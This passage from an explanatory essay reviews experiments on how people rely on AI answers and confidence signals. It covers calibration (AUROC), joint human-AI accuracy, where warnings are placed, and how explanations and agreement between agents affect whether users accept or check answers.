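| No signal | 72 of 80 | 18 of 20 | 90 | 80% |
| Signal that makes users warier of everything | 48 of 80 | 12 of 20 | 60 | 80% |
| Signal that helps users select | 56 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 60 | 93% |

With either signal, the pharmacists accept 60 answers instead of 90. With the first, they reject 6 wrong answers and 24 right ones, and the answers they still accept are no more likely to be right than before. An experiment that reported only total acceptance would show no difference between the two signals.

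Agreement with the AI is an ambiguous measure of reliance, because someone who would have given the same answer anyway also agrees. In many experiments, people therefore answer first and then see the AI's answer, and researchers count how often they switch. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of this research, lists agreement, switching, over-reliance and under-reliance as separate measures.

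The definition depends on how decisions turn out, so a pharmacist who checks an answer labelled "80%" counts as under-relying if the answer was right, even though checking was reasonable. She could avoid both over-reliance and under-reliance only if the signal separated right from wrong answers perfectly. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) puts the AUROC of language models' confidence signals mostly between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions. In its example, reducing a model's error rate from 25% to 5% means discarding more than half of its correct answers.

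### Whether people can answer what the machine cannot

Rejecting a doubtful answer helps only if the user has a better one. Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, calculated how well someone could do by choosing between her own answer and an AI's. In the simplest version she is right with probability h on every question, the AI is right with probability a, and she keeps her own answer whenever the AI's confidence implies a chance of being right below h. Then

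joint accuracy = h[aΦ(r) + (1 − a)Φ(r + d)] + a[1 − Φ(r)]

r = [ln(h / (1 − h)) − ln(a / (1 − a))] / d − d/2

Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, and d is the distance, in standard deviations, between the AI's confidence in its right answers and in its wrong ones. AUROC equals Φ(d/√2). The first term of the joint accuracy covers the questions she answers herself, and the second covers the right answers she takes from the AI.

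With h = 0.55, an AI with an accuracy of 0.66 and an AUROC of 0.76 gives a joint accuracy of 0.71, while an AI with an accuracy of 0.55 and an AUROC of 0.99 gives 0.77. Li and Steyvers call this an inversion, because the less accurate AI leads to better decisions. An inversion cannot happen if the person has nothing to contribute, because she should then accept every answer, and in that case the more accurate AI is always better.

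In a test of the prediction, 110 people watched three-second animations of coloured dots and judged which of four colours was the most common. In each of the 100 trials, participants gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and could then change their own answer before learning the correct one. The table compares the results with the formula's predictions for h = 0.55, the participants' average accuracy without help.

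| AI accuracy | AI AUROC | Predicted joint accuracy | Observed joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| 0.66 | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.78 |

The least accurate AI led to significantly better decisions than the first three. People can evidently use a good signal well when they get feedback after every trial. But an AUROC of 0.99 is far above what language models achieve on factual questions. With values from the two ends of the usual range, the formula gives 0.68 for an AI with an accuracy of 0.55 and an AUROC of 0.85, and 0.69 for one with an accuracy of 0.66 and an AUROC of 0.70, so the less accurate AI no longer scores higher. If its accuracy is 0.62 instead, the formula gives 0.72, and it scores higher again. A hospital choosing between two models of similar accuracy should therefore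 compare their AUROCs, but a higher AUROC probably won't make up for an 11-point gap in accuracy.

The formula also assumes that people do as well on the questions where the AI's confidence is low as on the others. In an older experiment that shows why this matters, *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 people to predict whether individuals in 1994 US census data earned more than $50,000 a year. Some participants saw how many times out of 10 the model was right about similar individuals. They trusted the model more when that number was high, but their decisions did not become more accurate. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) explain that people also struggled with the cases in which the model had low confidence.

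Human and machine errors are complementary when they fall on different cases. Suppose a model answers 100 cases and gets 84 right: 66 of the 70 where its confidence is high and 18 of the 30 where it is low. A person who accepts the model's answers on the 70 and gets 24 of the other 30 right herself raises the total to 90. If she also finds those 30 cases hard and gets only 18 right, the total stays at 84, even though she relied on the model only when its confidence was high.

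Participants in Zhang and colleagues' experiment had little to add to the model's predictions. They saw the eight facts that the model used, along with statistics from its training data. In some conditions the researchers withheld marital status, the most important fact, from the model and told participants so, but this lowered the model's accuracy only from 84% to 83%. The experiment also had only nine people in each of the eight combinations of conditions, so it could have missed a moderate improvement.

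The pharmacist is in a better position than these participants because she can look up the drug. She doesn't need to know the answer, as long as the signal leads her to check the right cases.

### Where the warning appears

In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) asked 192 people without medical jobs eight difficult medical questions. They showed everyone the same prepared answers from GPT-4o mini, four right and four wrong. Participants could check an answer by following its links or searching the web before deciding.

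A quarter of the participants saw no uncertainty information. Another quarter saw each word shaded red, with darker shades for lower token probabilities. The third group saw a diagram that split the answer into a central claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own uncertainty. The last group saw a single uncertainty bar for the whole answer.

| Display | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Final accuracy |
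|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 83% | 52% | 66% |
| Words (token level) | 89% | 57% | 65% |
| Arguments (relation level) | 82% | 52% | 65% |
| Whole answer (output level) | 77% | 55% | 62% |

Shading low-probability words raised people's agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%, an odds ratio of 1.62. Agreement rose by about 6 percentage points whether the AI's answer was right or wrong, so people relied on it more without getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Perhaps they assumed the unshaded words had been confirmed. A falsehood that the model generates with high probability would also be unshaded, and so would look reliable.

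The argument diagram did not change agreement, but it reduced checking. When participants saw the diagram, they clicked a link on 32% of questions, compared with 56% when they saw no uncertainty (odds ratio 0.42), and searched the web on 25%, compared with 34% (odds ratio 0.81). The size of the fall in clicking is less certain than its direction, because the separate estimates for right and wrong answers (12% and 20%) are hard to reconcile with the overall 32%.

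People who check less can still target their checks better. Those who saw the diagram searched on 34% of the wrong answers but only 16% of the right ones, while those who saw no uncertainty showed no significant difference between the two. However, neither final accuracy nor the time people took differed significantly between any of the displays.

The experiment cannot separate the effect of the display from the effect of the signal behind it, because the word shading used token probabilities while the other two displays used uncertainty that the model had stated. Villavicencio and colleagues argue that each level needs its own method and that using one method for all three would be unrealistic. They also did not select answers for the quality of the signal, and four right and four wrong answers give only 16 right-wrong pairs for judging how well the signal distinguishes right answers from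 wrong ones. A better signal might have made any of these displays more useful.

Poelitz and colleagues used the same warning throughout and varied only which outputs carried it. Their 210 participants read recorded exchanges in which a person described a puzzle piece and GPT-4.1 chose a piece and placed it. Participants then said whether they would accept the placement or step in. GPT-4.1 had chosen the right piece only about 36% of the time.

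| What participants saw | Right placements accepted | Wrong placements accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The model's original message | 79% | 78% |
| The message and a description of the chosen piece | 79% | 57% |
| The same, with warnings on about half of the wrong placements | 74% | 36% |
| The same, with warnings placed by the model's own uncertainty | 60% | 50% |

People shown the original message could not tell right placements from wrong ones. A plain description of the piece helped a lot, because they could compare it with the instruction. Well-targeted warnings helped further, but the researchers used the ground truth to target them, which no deployed system could do.

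The last row shows what a real system might achieve, with a warning whenever the model's probabilities for the possible pieces had high entropy. About 69% of these warnings fell on wrong placements, only slightly more than the 64% expected from random warnings. The acceptance rates imply that, out of 100 placements, people would accept about 65 with the description alone, and 44% of those would be right. With the model's warnings, they would accept about 54, and 40% of those would be right. Like the first signal in the pharmacists' table, the warnings led people to accept fewer placements without helping them choose the right ones.

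The difference between those two conditions was not statistically significant, so the model's warnings may have done no harm. But they were significantly worse than the well-placed warnings at helping people distinguish right from wrong placements. Participants found the model about equally unsure with both kinds of warning, so this difference comes from where the warnings appeared. Poelitz and colleagues measured what people said they would do after reading a recording. People working on a live task might have asked the model a question or noticed the mistake later.

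### What people go by instead

Most chatbots show no confidence figure, so users judge an answer from its text. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared those judgements with the models' own confidence, which they calculated from token probabilities, using P(True) for short answers. Across the two main experiments, 301 people read answers with explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o mini and estimated how likely each answer was to be right.

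People tended to overestimate the models' accuracy, and they were worse at telling right answers from wrong ones than the models' probabilities were. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. In the second experiment, the researchers wrote prompts that produced explanations in low-, medium- or high-confidence wording. When the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people estimated its accuracy more closely and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

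Some of the overestimation may come from the choice of questions. The researchers selected them to cover the whole range of model confidence, and the models answered only 50% to 63% of them correctly. Participants who expected the models' usual accuracy would therefore have been too optimistic. But this would not explain why longer explanations were more convincing. These are also older models, and newer ones may express doubt differently.

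Experienced users can see a confidence score and still make little use of it. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) organised trivia tournaments in which 23 skilled players formed teams and worked with 16 AI agents. On some questions, a team first agreed on its own answer, then saw two agents' answers, each with a confidence score and an explanation, and gave a final answer. Over 1,440 such decisions, the teams' accuracy rose from 43% to 82%, while an agent picked at random was right 59% of the time.

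Confidence scores contributed little to this success and did not strongly predict whether a team would switch. One of the researchers watched recordings of the games and noted the reasons teams gave for their decisions. Teams cited agreement with the AI agents in 54.8% of decisions, their own knowledge in 35.0%, and confidence scores in only 2.2%. The decisions attributed to confidence scores were right 52.3% of the time, but that figure is imprecise because it is based on only about 32 of the 1,440 decisions. Players may also have considered the scores without mentioning them.

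Ignoring the scores was often sensible, because different people had built the agents and 90% from one did not mean the same as 90% from another. When asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine, one agent answered "carbon" with 93% confidence and the other answered "nitrogen", which is correct, with 87%. When players and agents disagreed, choosing an answer by its confidence did little better than chance. Each agent's scores might have distinguished well between its own right and wrong answers and still have been useless for this comparison.

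Agreement was a more persuasive cue, though it could mislead. When adopting a correct AI answer would have helped, teams failed to do so in 3.9% of cases, but this rose to 64.5% when one agent repeated the team's own wrong answer. Teams abandoned a correct answer 1.7% of the time overall, but more than 10% of the time when both agents gave the same wrong answer. Two agents can make the same mistake, as can repeated samples from one model.

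The teams learned from results. When the two agents disagreed and one was right, teams picked the right one more often over the rounds, rising from 27% to 75% of cases. Gor and colleagues observed the games without varying the scores at random, so the tournament cannot show how much any one cue caused players to switch. But an earlier experiment that Poelitz and colleagues describe is also consistent with learning from results, because the accuracy people had observed affected acceptance more than stated confidence did.

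With enough feedback, people can also learn to interpret an AI's confidence signals and correct for them, as they did through repeated experience in *Learning to Trust* (2026), a later study by Li and Steyvers. In the paper's model, people adjust both how much they trust the AI in general and how strongly they respond to differences in its confidence. A pharmacist who rarely finds out which unchecked answers were wrong has much less to learn from.

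People also respond to what an answer claims. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) describes a lie-detection experiment in which participants saw an AI's judgement of whether a statement was truthful, given at one of five levels of confidence. The AI was right 54% of the time for one group and 89% for the other. Participants incorrectly rejected confident judgements that a statement was a lie. A high confidence level may be less persuasive when accepting the answer means calling someone a liar.

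### The same number on different tasks

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested similar displays on visual puzzles, in which people work out the missing panel of a pattern, and on logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. On both tasks, each person worked on ten problems, and the AI was right on six of them. Each display had 20 participants.

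| What people saw | Accuracy on visual puzzles | Accuracy on LSAT questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI answer only | within 53.5–60.5% | 48.5% |
| AI answer and probabilities for all options | 60.5% | 47.0% |
| AI answer and a language model's explanation | within 53.5–60.5% | 72.5% |

On the visual puzzles, probabilities gave the highest average score, but the differences between the AI displays were not significant. On the LSAT questions, probabilities gave the lowest average score, and explanations did much better than any other display. People who saw probabilities on the LSAT questions accepted only 55% of the AI's right answers. They would have scored higher, at 60%, if they had accepted every AI answer.

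Explanations may help more on the LSAT than on visual puzzles because a reader can check each step against the text of the question. When the AI was wrong on a visual puzzle, people who saw a language model's explanation found the right answer only 16% of the time, compared with 37.5% for people who saw probabilities, although this difference was not quite significant. In a separate study with 27 people, explanations of the visual puzzles made participants more confident but not more accurate. The two tasks are hard to compare directly because the probabilities came from a specialised puzzle-solving network for the visual puzzles and from ChatGPT-5 for the LSAT.

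The visual puzzle results also suggest that people could have made better decisions with the probabilities they saw. Cohen, Feng and colleagues applied a fixed rule to these people's responses. It accepted the AI's answer if the AI's top two probabilities were far enough apart and otherwise kept the person's answer. The rule was 69.5% accurate, compared with 60.5% for the people themselves. The researchers devised it after the experiment, so it might do less well on new puzzles.

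Showing users an accurate confidence signal can make them worse at judging when to rely on a model. They may treat every answer without a warning as verified, reject correct answers because of a number they find hard to interpret, or stop doing checks that would have caught an error. The supplier could avoid some of these problems by applying a confidence threshold itself and withholding answers that fall below it, but users then couldn't use what they know about the case to judge those answers.

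None of these experiments matches her work in how often the AI is wrong. In the recent experiments that fixed or reported the AI's accuracy, it was usually wrong in a third to two thirds of cases. People have good reason to stay alert when the AI gets every second question wrong, but they may stop checking for errors when it gets only one in twenty wrong.

Researchers have a practical reason for using unreliable AI in these studies, since frequent errors make tests shorter. Suppose a supplier wants to know whether a new display reduces users' acceptance of wrong answers from 30% to 20%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the supplier needs about 290 independent decisions on wrong answers for each display. If only 5% of answers are wrong, users must judge about 5,800 answers with each display. The supplier could add known errors so that fewer answers are needed, but users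 would be working with a less reliable tool than the one the supplier plans to sell.
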